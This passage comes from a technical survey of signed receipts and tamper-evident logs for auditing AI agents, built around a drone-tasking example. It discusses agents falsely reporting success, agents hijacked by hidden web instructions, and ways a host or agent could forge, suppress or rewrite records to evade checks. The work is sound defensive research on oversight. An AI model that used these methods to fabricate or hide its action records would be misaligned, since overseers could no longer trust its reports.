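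The type of receipt also matters. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a design for financial agents in which a receipt showing progress cannot replace one that authorises a commitment. The prototype does not stop an agent from using the same receipt twice, which would require a record of used receipts. *RegenHarness* (2026) applies a gate to robots. A robot's own "done" signal can count as evidence but is never enough alone, and the gate rejects evidence for an outdated version of the task. The patrol message would need the same protection if the operator changed the search area mid-flight.

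A gate works only if a missing check counts as a failure. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that on GitHub, a required check with the status "skipped" counts as passed. An agent's work could then pass without anyone examining the evidence, so the gate has to report a failure when a receipt is absent. As a result, a lost receipt also stops a legitimate action. If the control service sent drone 7 to area B but its receipt never arrived, the gate would hold back a true message, and the patrol would have to wait for it.

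## Who has to sign the record for it to be independent of the agent?

A gate that waits for a receipt offers no protection against whoever holds the signing key, because that party can sign a receipt for an order nobody sent. A party without the key cannot forge a receipt, but it may still stop the signer from writing one or keep it from reaching the checker. The table below compares five possible signers in order of distance from the agent. The caller is the party that gave the agent the task.

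| Signer | Who could forge a record | Who could suppress a record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The agent, an attacker who has taken control of it, or the host | The agent, the attacker or the host |
| The runtime | The host or an intruder in the runtime | The host, an intruder, or an agent that can act outside the runtime |
| A gateway run by the host | The host or an intruder in the gateway | The host, or an agent or runtime with another route to the tool |
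| The receiving service | The organisation that runs the service, or a thief with its key | The service, or anyone who carries or stores the receipt |
| The caller and the service together | Only the two acting together | Either one, by refusing to sign |

These answers assume that each signer has sole control of its key.

### Records signed on the host's side

Most hosts already keep records close to the agent. According to Figuera, monitoring products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect them from inside the agent's process. These records help developers find out why an agent did something, because they include prompts and reasoning that no outside service sees. They are poor evidence if the agent is compromised, because an attacker who takes over the agent through instructions hidden in a web page may also control the code that writes the record. This is true even if the agent signs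 the record, as it does with its own action receipts in the Agent Passport System, one of the projects that Figuera surveys. The signature shows which agent made a statement but not whether the statement is true.

Keeping the key in the runtime, as Basu's NabaOS does, stops the language model from forging records, provided the agent can't get the key. An agent that can run any command on the runtime's machine might find it there. Figuera objects that the host still controls the runtime and could write anything in the record. This objection matters more if someone has reason to suspect the host. In the studies of false success described earlier, the models made the false statements, and a runtime's record can expose some errors of that kind.

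A gateway's signature is more independent of the agent because the gateway keeps its key in a separate program or on a separate machine, where an attacker inside the agent's process cannot reach it directly. The developers of Pipelock, a security gateway for agents, distinguish three arrangements and consider a key inside the agent's process the weakest. Pipelock uses a separate signing program that the host runs. The developers also plan a version in which an independent third party signs, the only arrangement that would constrain a dishonest host. Figuera reports that they had not released it by May 2026.

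### What a gateway can prove about its own decisions

protect-mcp, the reference software for Farley's decision receipts, is a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. It signs for whoever runs it. If that is the host, a dishonest host could sign an "allow" or a "deny" for a request that the agent never made. It could also send a real request around the gateway and leave no receipt.

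In Farley's format, a gateway can cite outside evidence for its decision by listing the grounds and the source of each in the receipt. For example, the gateway in the headquarters might allow the drone order because an airspace office had cleared area B. But the gateway writes the whole receipt, so the office's name on it does not by itself prove that the office cleared the area.

Farley therefore sets four conditions before a checker may count such evidence as independent:

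- The source's own signature accompanies its statement.
- The checker has obtained the source's public key from outside the receipt, and it is the key that the receipt identifies.
- The checker has grounds to believe that the gateway's owner does not control the source's key.
- The signature is valid for that statement.

The condition about control is the hardest to meet. A checker can easily see that two keys are different, but one organisation can hold both. Farley treats different keys as necessary but not sufficient and leaves the checker to decide who controls them, which requires knowing something about the organisations involved.

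Even a genuine signed clearance from the airspace office has limited value, because it is not tied to the receipt and the gateway could attach it to several orders. A checker still has to confirm that the clearance was for area B and that it was current when the gateway allowed the order.

### What two signatures fail to establish

The optional second signature in xkumakichi's draft comes from the delegating party, not the receiving service. The agent sends this party its record of the call, and the party can decline or sign the record with its own key, which the agent never receives.

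The value of the second signature depends on what the delegating party checks before signing. xkumakichi recommends that the party at least confirm that the record names it correctly and matches a task it delegated, for example by recomputing the input hash. The party does not need to have seen the result.

Suppose the headquarters' tasking system delegated the order for drone 7 to the agent, and the agent never sent it to the control service. The agent's software could still write and sign a record with the correct input hash, an invented output hash and a claim of success. The record would match the tasking system's order, so the tasking system would sign it too, and both signatures would be valid even though the call never took place.

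xkumakichi acknowledges this problem. Two valid signatures show that both parties accepted the same record, but not that either of them saw everything in it, that it is correct, or that they did not conspire. The draft also does not treat the signers as independent observers if they share a process, an operating organisation or a system for managing keys. An earlier version had claimed more. Its abstract stated that the second signature prevents one party from fabricating a record, and xkumakichi removed this claim in June 2026.

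A second signature from the receiving service is stronger evidence, because the service received the call and produced the answer. Signet, another project that Figuera surveys, added this in version 0.4, in which the tool server signs its responses with its own key. Forging a record signed by both parties requires both to cooperate. But suppression becomes easier if the checker discards records with only one signature, because either party can then block the evidence by refusing to sign. xkumakichi's format avoids this by accepting records that only the agent has signed but giving them less weight.

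Both drafts are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not standards or working group documents. The IETF's page for the June version of Farley's draft lists no publication stream or intended status. Version 03 followed in August 2026 and expires on 2 March 2027. xkumakichi's draft reached version 03 on 2 July 2026, six weeks after its first version, and expires on 3 January 2027. Both authors have changed the rules for making or checking receipts between versions, so software written for an early version may reject receipts that follow a later one.

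### How Sello works

Sello, the protocol that Figuera published in May 2026, has the receiving service sign the record instead. Figuera compares it to Apple's system for finding lost objects. An AirTag has no internet connection, but nearby iPhones send encrypted reports of its position that only its owner can read. In Sello, the agent corresponds to the AirTag and the services it calls to the iPhones.

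The principal, whom Figuera calls the owner, must be able to read the receipts even if the host is hostile. In the drone example, the principal could be an inspection office at the headquarters, and the host could be a contractor that runs the agent. The protocol has the following steps:

1. The inspection office creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key.
2. The issuer of the agent's authorisation token, a digital pass that the agent shows to services, writes the office's public key into the token and signs it. The token can also list the logs to which services should send receipts.
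3. The agent calls the drone control service and presents the token. The service checks the issuer's signature, then carries out or refuses the order.
4. The service writes the body of the receipt and encrypts it with the office's public key.
5. The service adds a readable header, which contains an identifier for its signing key, a hash of the token and the address of a log. It signs the header and the encrypted body together.
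6. The service submits the receipt to a public Merkle log, which returns proof that the receipt is in the log.
7. The inspection office later computes the hash of the token and asks the log for receipts with that hash. For each one, it checks the log's proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the body.

In simplified form, with ‖ again meaning "joined end to end":

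receipt = Sign(service's private key, header ‖ Encrypt(principal's public key, body))

The public key is in the token because the service otherwise has no reliable way to get it. A control service that works for several headquarters may not know whose agent is calling. If the agent could supply the key, an attacker who controlled the agent would supply his own, and the headquarters could not read the receipts. Changing the key inside the token breaks the issuer's signature. Figuera searched the existing token specifications and found no earlier use of this method. The closest, DPoP, ties a token to a signing key rather than an encryption key.

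Encryption lets a public log store receipts without revealing the orders. The headers remain readable, so an observer can see which service signed and count the receipts for each token. Anyone who has the token can compute its hash and find the matching receipts, but can't decrypt them. Figuera requires each token to contain at least 128 bits of unpredictable data so that nobody should be able to guess it. If the inspection office loses its private key, it can no longer read any of its past receipts.

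Figuera also outlines, but has not built, an extension in which the service encrypts each receipt to a second key, such as a regulator's. In the drone example, a board of inquiry could then read the receipts without the inspection office's help.

### Sello's adversary and its assumptions

Figuera assumes an adversary that controls the agent, the runtime, the host's network and all of the host's monitoring systems. The adversary can also read the entire public log and submit anything to it, but does not have the services' signing keys or the principal's private key. A contractor in this position could delete its own logs and have the agent report anything, but it could not forge a receipt from the control service.

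The adversary can still suppress evidence by having the agent act without calling any service that issues receipts. A later section covers this problem and a related one, logs that return only some of their entries.

Figuera's list of keys that the adversary lacks does not include the token issuer's key, although the protocol depends on it. If the contractor also issued the tokens, it could give the agent a second token with the contractor's own encryption key. The control service would accept it and sign genuine receipts, but only the contractor could read them. The inspection office would search for the hash of the original token and find nothing. Someone outside the host therefore has to issue the tokens.

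The registry of public keys needs the same protection. An attacker who could add a false entry could sign receipts as the drone control service. Figuera describes the current registry, a single signed file, as a stopgap.

Sello also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest and uncompromised during the period in question. If every service colludes with the host, the principal cannot detect records they invent together. But one honest service does not make the others' receipts reliable. An honest weather service would correctly record the agent's requests for forecasts, but the principal could not use those receipts to tell whether a dishonest control service had invented an order for drone 7.

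Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services. If the control service could move a drone only after another organisation had reserved the airspace, a real order would leave receipts from both, so a lone receipt from the control service would look suspicious. Figuera offers this as an additional safeguard, not a cryptographic guarantee. It doesn't help when an action involves only one service.

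A dishonest service can also sign an old event again. Under Figuera's rule, the principal treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same signing key, token, action type, input, output and time to the second. A service could get around this rule by putting a new time on the receipt.

### Figuera's comparison of eight systems

Figuera compares Sello with seven other projects on four properties. The table gives his scores and each project's signer as he describes it in the text.

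| System | Who signs | Receiving service signs | Encrypted to principal | Public log | Principal can search the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent platform | No | No | No | No |
| Signet | The tool server, among others | No | Partial | No | No |
| Pipelock | A separate program run by the host | No | No | No | No |
| Agent Passport System | The agent | No | No | No | No |
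| Farley's draft | A gateway | No | No | No | No |
| AgentROA | A gateway run by the host | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attested Intelligence | A gateway on the host's side | No | No | Partial | No |
| Sello | The receiving service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Figuera compares his own design, Sello, with its rivals on the four properties he designed it to have. These properties do not matter equally when testing for independence. The signer determines whether the host can forge a receipt, while encryption mainly makes a public log safe to use. A system without a public log also loses the point for letting the principal search it.

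Figuera calls Signet the closest existing system to Sello and writes that Signet's tool server signs with its own key, but the table gives Signet a "no" for signing by the receiving service. He does not explain the contradiction. Signet does lack a public log, and it reuses the signing identity for encryption, so the principal has no separate key.

Farley's score for the log is also out of date. A month after Figuera's paper, the June version of Farley's draft added an optional way to submit receipts to Rekor, a public log for software signatures, so the draft might now get a "partial".

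The comparison still supports the limited conclusion that receipts from six of the seven rivals would not alone convince a checker who distrusts the host, because they are signed with a key that belongs to the agent or to systems on the host's side. The projects may have other aims, as Figuera acknowledges for the Agent Passport System. The drawback of Sello's independence is that every receiving service must take part, and none had adopted it when Figuera wrote.

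### A recorder that the principal controls

A principal who owns the machine the agent runs on can keep the record there. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that logs what agents do on a person's own computer. Zhang calls it a kernel, but it runs as an ordinary program outside the operating system. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks each one against the agent's permissions and budget, adds an entry to a Merkle log and returns the entry's number and hash. It can also hold certain actions until a person approves them.

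The agent cannot change PunkGo's log, but it supplies much of the log's content. The agent runs commands outside PunkGo, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that each hash has the right format, but not that it matches any real data. An agent that had never contacted the drone control service could submit the hash of an invented reply, and PunkGo would log the command as successful.

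Zhang states this limit and compares PunkGo to the public logs of website certificates, which record that an authority issued a certificate but don't check that its contents are correct. PunkGo's log proves only what the agent claimed and when. Figuera credits PunkGo with more than this, summarizing it as a system in which the owner observes every action at the kernel level.

PunkGo also leaves refused actions out of its log. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of which exceeded its permissions. The log contained only the 15 permitted actions. Farley's gateway would have signed a "deny" receipt for each of the other five.

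Zhang's guarantees hold against untrusted agents but not against someone with full administrative rights on the machine, who could stop PunkGo, edit its database and rebuild the log. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner, who has little reason to deceive himself. But a contractor in a dispute with the headquarters could object that the headquarters had rewritten a log kept on its own machine. To address this in future versions, Zhang proposes publishing the state of the log elsewhere and running PunkGo in hardware that can prove which software it is running.

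### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation lets someone check which software is running on a machine that another party administers. When a protected program starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement. The processor signs the measurement with a key built into the chip, and the chip's manufacturer certifies the matching public key. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value expected for an approved version of the software. The party that wants to rely on the program then acts on the result.

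The protected program can also create its own signing key and have the processor include the public key in the signed statement. As long as the private key never leaves protected memory, any receipt signed with that key must come from the measured program.

The host of an attested gateway still runs the machine, but it can't forge records undetected, because it can't read the gateway's key and altering the program would change the measurement. The host can still suppress records by switching the machine off or sending a request by another route. Attestation also doesn't make the approved program correct. If the program has a fault that makes it sign "success" too early, its measurement will still match the approved one.

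A measurement taken at start-up does not show what happens to the program later. According to OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, part of a firmware project's documentation, a device can supply signed evidence about its state both at first contact and periodically afterwards. The US non-profit MITRE and several industry partners have published a draft framework for continuous attestation, which is open for public review.

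### TRACE

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) took on governance of TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification that applies hardware attestation to agents. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and then contributed it to the foundation.

A record in TRACE (2026), a developer preview released in June, combines several kinds of evidence about one agent. It includes the model's identity, the type of processor, the measurement, a hash of the policy in force, whether the system enforced that policy, the verifier's result and a link to an entry in a public log. The preview supports certain processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

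TRACE divides attestation among three roles defined in an existing internet specification (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The attester is the machine that supplies evidence, the verifier assesses that evidence, and the relying party uses the assessment. If the host also runs the verifier, it can approve its own machine. The headquarters would have to run the verifier itself or choose one that the contractor does not control. It would also need to know which software the expected measurement corresponds to. A contractor that supplies both the program and the expected measurement can make the two match, unless someone else has inspected the program and computed the measurement independently.

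A TRACE record proves less about AI agents than OPAQUE's chief executive suggested when telling Infosecurity Magazine that TRACE makes it possible to "prove what they actually did". The record's entry for tool use contains only a hash of the transcript and the number of calls. A count of zero would contradict an agent's report of "drone re-tasked", but if the count was three, a checker would need the transcript to find out whether one of the calls concerned drone 7. Even a complete transcript would end with the control service's reply and would not show what the aircraft did.

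### When the host owns the processor

Researchers with physical access to machines have broken the attestation of commercial processors. If such an attack exposes the key that signs measurements, the attacker can run a different program and still sign the approved gateway's measurement. The verifier would accept it because the signature would be valid and the measurement would match the expected value.

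Attestation therefore protects better against people who reach the machine through software than against a host that owns it. Secure Encrypted Virtualization, the AMD technology that TRACE uses, encrypts a program's memory so that a cloud company's administrators cannot read it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But a host that owns the machine can also open the case, attach equipment and take as long as it needs without anyone outside noticing.

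The machine's location therefore matters. If the contractor keeps the gateway in its own building, attestation makes fraud harder and more expensive but cannot rule it out. The contractor would need a technical attack, whereas with an ordinary log it could just edit a file. If the gateway is in a guarded room at the headquarters, or in a data centre whose operator has no interest in the outcome, the contractor would first have to get to the machine, which makes an attested receipt much stronger evidence against the contractor.

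### One contractor for the agent and the drone service

Suppose one contractor supplies both the agent and the drone control service, runs them on its own servers and manages all the signing keys. The control service signs a receipt stating that it accepted the order for drone 7 at 14:32. Judged by its position, the service is well separated from the agent and appears to be the best single signer in the table at the start of this section.

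The receipt still helps catch the model's mistakes, because the model cannot sign a receipt for an order it never sent. If the contractor is honest, the headquarters could find such an error without an outside signer.

The same receipt is weak evidence in a dispute with the contractor. Suppose a patrol is attacked because no drone was watching area B, and the contractor is liable if its system failed to send the order. The contractor could sign a new receipt timestamped 14:32 and change the runtime's log to match. A separate gateway would not help if the contractor ran that too, because all the matching records at headquarters would still come from the contractor.

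The designs described above all exclude this case or warn about it. Figuera assumes an adversary without the service's key, which this contractor has. Under xkumakichi's rule, two signatures from the contractor's systems would not count as two independent observers. They would also fail Farley's condition that the source's key be outside the signer's control, even if every system had a different key.

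Shared ownership can also cause errors without any dishonesty. If the contractor's engineers used the same faulty code to convert map coordinates in the agent's tools and in the control service, both systems would record the same wrong area, and the matching records would appear to confirm it.

The headquarters could keep the contractor but run the control service on its own machines and create the signing key there. The contractor could not then sign a receipt after an incident, although its software would still determine what the key signs. Attestation could show which version of the software was running, but this would help only if someone independent had examined that version.

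The headquarters could also place its own gateway between the agent and the control service and sign each request and reply as they pass. If the contractor also has a gateway, Farley's format lets both receipts include the same hash of the agent, the type of action, its scope and the time, so a checker can match them. The headquarters' gateway would prove what the control service answered at 14:32, though not that the answer was true, and the contractor could not change that record later.

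To catch a false answer, the headquarters needs evidence from someone who does not depend on the contractor. An airspace office that has to reserve area B before a drone enters could sign its own record of the reservation. The company that runs the radio link to the aircraft could sign a record of whether a command passed over the link, though it might not know what the command contained. If neither had a record of drone 7 at 14:32, the control service's receipt would be in serious doubt, even with a valid signature.

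## Can a record be altered or deleted after it is written?

Anyone who can write to the storage can alter or delete a record. Cryptography can only let a checker detect the change, not prevent it. Signatures alone do not reveal that a signer has replaced a receipt or that someone has removed one. The checker needs records that depend on each other and a hash that the keeper of the log cannot alter to detect these changes.

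### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

Here h_i is the hash stored with entry i, and ‖ again means "joined end to end". The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed value, such as a row of zeros, in place of the previous hash.

Suppose the gateway at the headquarters logs four orders, and someone later changes "area B" to "area C" in the second order. The short hashes in the table are invented, and a real hash is usually written as 64 characters.

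| Entry | Order | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:30 Drone 7: report position | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:32 Drone 7: move to area B (now "area C") | a94d | 03f8 |
| 3 | 14:40 Drone 4: return to base | 52b0 | e617 |
| 4 | 14:55 Drone 7: report position | d86f | 4b2a |

A checker who recomputes the chain from the start gets the stored hash for entry 1 and a different hash for every later entry. The first mismatch is at entry 2, where the edit happened. The editor could replace the stored hash of entry 2 with 03f8, but then entry 3 would fail, because its stored hash was computed from a94d. Deleting or moving entry 2 would break the chain in the same way.

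Hash chains are now common in proposed formats for agent logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires the chain and makes signatures optional, while Farley's draft makes the chain optional. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing such records is new.

### Rewriting the whole chain

An editor who controls the whole file can change a record without leaving a broken link. Hashing requires no key, so the editor can change entry 2 and then recompute the stored hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4. The new chain is consistent, but it ends in 4b2a instead of d86f. The editor can also delete entry 2 and recompute everything after it. A reader who never saw d86f cannot tell that the file has been altered.

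Signatures limit alteration and deletion only if the editor lacks the signing key. A host that both keeps and signs the log can sign the altered version. If the drone control service signs each entry and the host only stores them, the host cannot change "area B" to "area C" without invalidating the signature. It could still drop the entry and relink the rest, unless each signature also covers the previous entry's hash. Even then, the host could cut entries off the end, because the shorter chain would still be valid.

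### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

The last hash in a chain, called the head, depends on every entry before it. Someone outside the host who stored the head, d86f, at 15:00 can therefore detect any later change to the four entries. That person needs a copy of the log only when checking it, and the head is typically 32 bytes, however long the log is.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used this principle to guard against a timestamping service issuing false timestamps. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. In their digital version, a customer sends the service the hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate containing that hash, the time, a serial number and data from the previous customer's certificate. The service later tells the customer the identity of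 the next requester.

Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs, which should contain the hash of the disputed document. The service cannot easily back-date a document, because other customers already hold the certificates that would need to contain its hash. It cannot post-date one either, because it would need hashes from requests that have not yet arrived. The method shows only that a document was submitted between the requests before and after it, so the timing is imprecise when requests are rare.

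The remaining attack is to make a fake chain of certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. Regularly publishing the head of the real chain where many people will keep a copy, such as in a printed newspaper, makes this much harder because the fake chain would have to lead to the published value.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service. The document's hash determines which k members of a network must sign and date it, so the customer can't choose members who would help them cheat. If a fraction ε of the members would cheat, a forger has to try about (1/ε)^k documents before all the chosen signers are members who would. If half the members would cheat and k = 40, that is about a trillion attempts.

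### A chain that the vendor keeps

*halo-record*, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, applies the same idea to AI agents. It runs inside the agent's software and writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval as one record in a hash chain. Each record contains hashes and redacted summaries of the arguments instead of the raw data. The company that supplies the agent keeps the file, and its customer can verify the chain without a key.

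An independent party, called a witness, periodically stores the number of records in the log and the hash of the latest record (the head hash). It never sees the records. To check the log later, the customer finds the record with that number and compares its hash with the one the witness stored.

The project's documentation claims that a chain held only by the vendor "proves integrity", and that a witness is needed for completeness. In the Hacker News discussion of brian_kuan's *Show HN*, which announced the package, a commenter asked why a vendor that can delete a day and recompute the chain could not also edit a record and recompute it. The objection is correct, because without a witness the chain exposes only changes made by people who cannot rewrite the whole file. Kuan replied that the protection comes from publishing heads on a schedule, and that a customer would notice a missed checkpoint.

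The interval between checkpoints determines how much the vendor can rewrite. If the witness stores heads at 14:00 and 15:00, the vendor has 28 minutes to change the 14:32 order without leaving a trace in the chain. The customer also needs a reason to trust the witness, since a vendor that runs its own witness could replace the stored head too. When Help Net Security's *Halo-record* described the package in August 2026, Kuan planned to fund the project through a hosted witness service. He said the adopters so far were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

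### Keys that the machine erases

A machine that is often offline cannot deliver each new head to a witness. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for such a machine that protects old entries even if an attacker later takes over the machine. The machine authenticates every entry with a different key and erases each key after use.

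The machine and a trusted computer first agree on a secret key, A_0. For each entry j, the machine then takes three steps, shown here in simplified form:

1. It extends the hash chain: Y_j = H(Y_{j−1} ‖ entry_j).
2. It computes a message authentication code over Y_j with the current key, A_j.
3. It computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and overwrites A_j.

Suppose an attacker takes over the drone control service just after entry 500. He finds A_501 in memory but cannot compute the earlier keys from it, because reversing the hash function is infeasible. If he edits entry 300, he can repair the chain of hashes but not the authentication codes for entries 300 to 500. The trusted computer has A_0, so it can compute every key and find the mismatch.

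The attacker can still delete the last 201 entries. But he can't continue the log from entry 299, because that requires A_300, and he can't write a valid closing entry there either, so the trusted computer will notice that the log is incomplete. If he breaks in after the machine has written entry 500 but before it has replaced the key, he can also forge that entry.

The main limitation, as Kelsey later wrote in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), is that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". After the takeover, the control service writes whatever the attacker wants. He may leave the old entries alone and add plausible new ones, so the log will pass every check. If the break-in left no entry, investigators cannot tell when the log stopped being reliable. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a clever attacker could log a fake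 attack hours after the real one, so that false entries written in between appear to predate the takeover.

Whoever knows A_0 could also forge the log. In the same email, Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a version that avoids this by using digital signatures.

How often the machine should contact the trusted computer depends on how often the machine's owner expects it to be taken over. If that could happen every minute, the machine has to send its entries at least once a minute. If it has a fast, reliable and constant connection, it can send each entry as it writes it, and the scheme is unnecessary.

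### Merkle logs and short proofs

Checking a hash chain is slow when the log is long, because a checker has to follow every link between an old entry and the current head to confirm that one leads to the other. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their own design needs a 3-kilobyte proof.

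The design builds on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For the four drone orders, let a, b, c and d be the hashes of entries 1 to 4. Then:

g = H(a ‖ b)

h = H(c ‖ d)

root = H(g ‖ h)

The root depends on every entry, like the head of a chain. The log's keeper signs and publishes a new root as the log grows.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 2, the keeper supplies a and h. The checker hashes entry 2 to get b, combines a with b to get g, and combines g with h to get a root. If this root matches the published one, the entry is in that version of the log. The checker doesn't need to see the other entries.

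Each hash in the proof takes the checker one level up the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A log of 2^20 entries, just over a million, has 20 levels above the entries' own hashes, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one more hash to the proof.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains every entry from an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log grows from four entries to seven, and l is the combined hash of entries 5 to 7. The new root is H(old root ‖ l), so a checker who kept the old root needs only l to confirm that the first four entries have not changed. If someone had changed entry 2, the old root and l would no longer produce the new root.

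Proofs between other sizes can take more hashes. A proof from three entries to seven takes four. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an upper limit that comes to 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a log that has grown to 2^20 entries.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates wrongly issued in their names. A certificate authority can still issue a false certificate, but it is hard to do so secretly because the main browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. The industry has not adopted version 2.0, but the version in use relies on the same kind of tree.

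Receipts could use the same tree, but the proofs help only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows no one will audit a new entry or root can tamper with it undetected. In their design, whoever adds an entry should immediately request an inclusion proof, and auditors should keep requesting consistency proofs between old and new roots.

### Different histories for different readers

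A dishonest keeper can maintain two versions of the same log. Suppose a contractor keeps the drone log and shows the inspection office a version in which drone 7 received an order to move to area B, but shows the airspace office a version without that order. Each version has its own signed root and valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither office can detect the deception alone.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in Certificate Transparency. Their specification leaves the solution to other work and meanwhile treats each log as a trusted third party.

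The two offices can expose the contractor by comparing roots. If their roots for a log of 1,000 entries differ, the contractor's signatures on them prove that it kept two histories. If one root covers 1,000 entries and the other 1,200, the offices can ask for a consistency proof, which the contractor cannot produce. Crosby and Wallach propose that anyone who adds an entry immediately pass the resulting root to auditors, who then exchange roots among themselves. This works only if at least one auditor is honest and some auditor checks each root.

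Witnesses can make this comparison before readers rely on a root. Each witness stores the last root it countersigned and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers accept a root only if at least three have countersigned it. Two conflicting roots would need six countersignatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Sello requires a log with witnesses for this reason. The witnesses confirm only that the log has a single history, not that its entries are true.

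Without a central log, two machines can exchange their current chain hashes and each record the other's in its own log, an extension that Schneier and Kelsey call a hash lattice. If the headquarters' gateway and the airspace office did this every ten minutes, and the contractor later rewrote an old order in the gateway's log, that log would no longer match the hashes in the airspace office's log. The contractor would have to compromise both systems to hide the change.

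### Write-once storage

Preventing deletion requires hardware, such as the recordable CDs, other write-once disks and paper printouts that Schneier and Kelsey list. They also mention that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked an intruder through his laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer to keep a log. An intruder coming in over the network could not erase what was already printed.

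Such media preserve a false entry as reliably as a true one, for example if the control service records "success" for an order it refused. Someone with physical access can also destroy the disk, or write an altered log to a new disk and discard the original. Storing the head hash elsewhere would expose the replacement.

Many commercial write-once storage products are sealed appliances. In slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of such a product depends on the appliance working correctly. The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and whoever administers the appliance, whereas the keeper of a Merkle log has to prove that the old entries are still there.

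### When a thief has the signing key

A thief who steals the control service's signing key at 18:00 can sign a receipt timestamped 14:32, and nothing in the receipt distinguishes it from a genuine one signed before the theft. Accepting every receipt timestamped before 18:00 would mean the headquarters also accepts the forgery, while rejecting every receipt signed with that key would mean losing years of genuine records.

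Sello avoids this dilemma by using the time the public log added the receipt, which the signer does not control. When a service's key becomes unsafe, the registry of public keys lists the time of revocation. The principal rejects any receipt the log added at or after that time and still accepts earlier ones. Figuera believes this rule is new for transparency logs, though linked timestamping uses the same principle of having other parties' records establish the date.

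The table shows how the rule applies to four receipts that all give the time as 14:32. The theft took place at 18:00, and the revocation time is 20:00.

| Receipt | Time the log added it | Result under Sello's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, submitted at once | 14:32 | Accepted correctly |
| Forged before the revocation | 19:00 | Accepted wrongly |
| Genuine, delayed by a failed connection | 20:10 | Rejected wrongly |
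| Forged after the revocation | 21:00 | Rejected correctly |

The rule limits the damage but still lets through the forgery from 19:00. Figuera acknowledges this gap between theft and revocation. An earlier revocation time would exclude the forgery, but it would also exclude any genuine receipts from those two hours. The large difference between 14:32 and 19:00 should make a checker suspicious, but a failed connection could also explain it.

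Sello also allows principals to use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so a principal might keep accepting forgeries for up to a day after the revocation. And the rule depends on accurate timestamps in the log. A thief working with the log's keeper could backdate a new entry. Witnesses could expose this only if they recorded when they countersigned each root.

Erasing keys, as Schneier and Kelsey propose, would protect receipts signed before a key is stolen, without relying on the log's clock. Sello does not do this. Figuera writes that stronger protection would require a new key for every call, which has its own drawbacks.

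### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Nobody could alter a tamper-proof record. Hash chains and Merkle logs are only tamper-evident, meaning a checker can detect a change. Write-once media come closer to tamper-proof, but they can still burn or disappear.

Detecting a change also doesn't recover the original entry. If an editor leaves the old hashes in place, the first mismatch shows where the change is. If the editor recomputes the chain and a witness's hash reveals the change, the checker learns only that the editor altered something written before the witness stored that hash. In the drone example, the headquarters might discover that someone rewrote the past hour's log but still not know whether the missing order sent drone 7 to area B or area C.

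If a trustworthy hash of the original order survives and the order had only a few possible values, an investigator can recover it by hashing each possible value and comparing the results with the surviving hash. Otherwise, the order can be recovered only if someone kept a copy. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying digital records and rely on replication to preserve them, which means storing the full log in several places. A witness that holds only a count and a hash has no copy of the records to restore.

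## How would anyone notice an action that left no record?

Hash chains and witnesses protect existing log entries. An action that never produced an entry leaves the chain intact. To notice the omission, a checker needs a rule about which actions should have entries.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes such a rule and calls it agent nonrepudiation. In security, nonrepudiation means that a party who has acted cannot later deny it. The paper is mainly about researchers who might invent results, but one section extends the argument to AI agents.

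The definition starts with a designation, D, which picks out the class of actions that the log must account for, such as tool calls, file writes or messages. In simplified form:

for every executed action x with D(x) = 1, the log contains an entry (agent, input and output, position in the session)

Nobody, including the agent and its host, can later deny or change any part of the entry without a checker rejecting the log and locating the change. The drone order's entry would establish which agent sent the order, what the order and the reply were, and which actions came before and after. The entry covers only what the recorder observed at the time. Running the agent again would not test the entry, because the same model can produce a different output.

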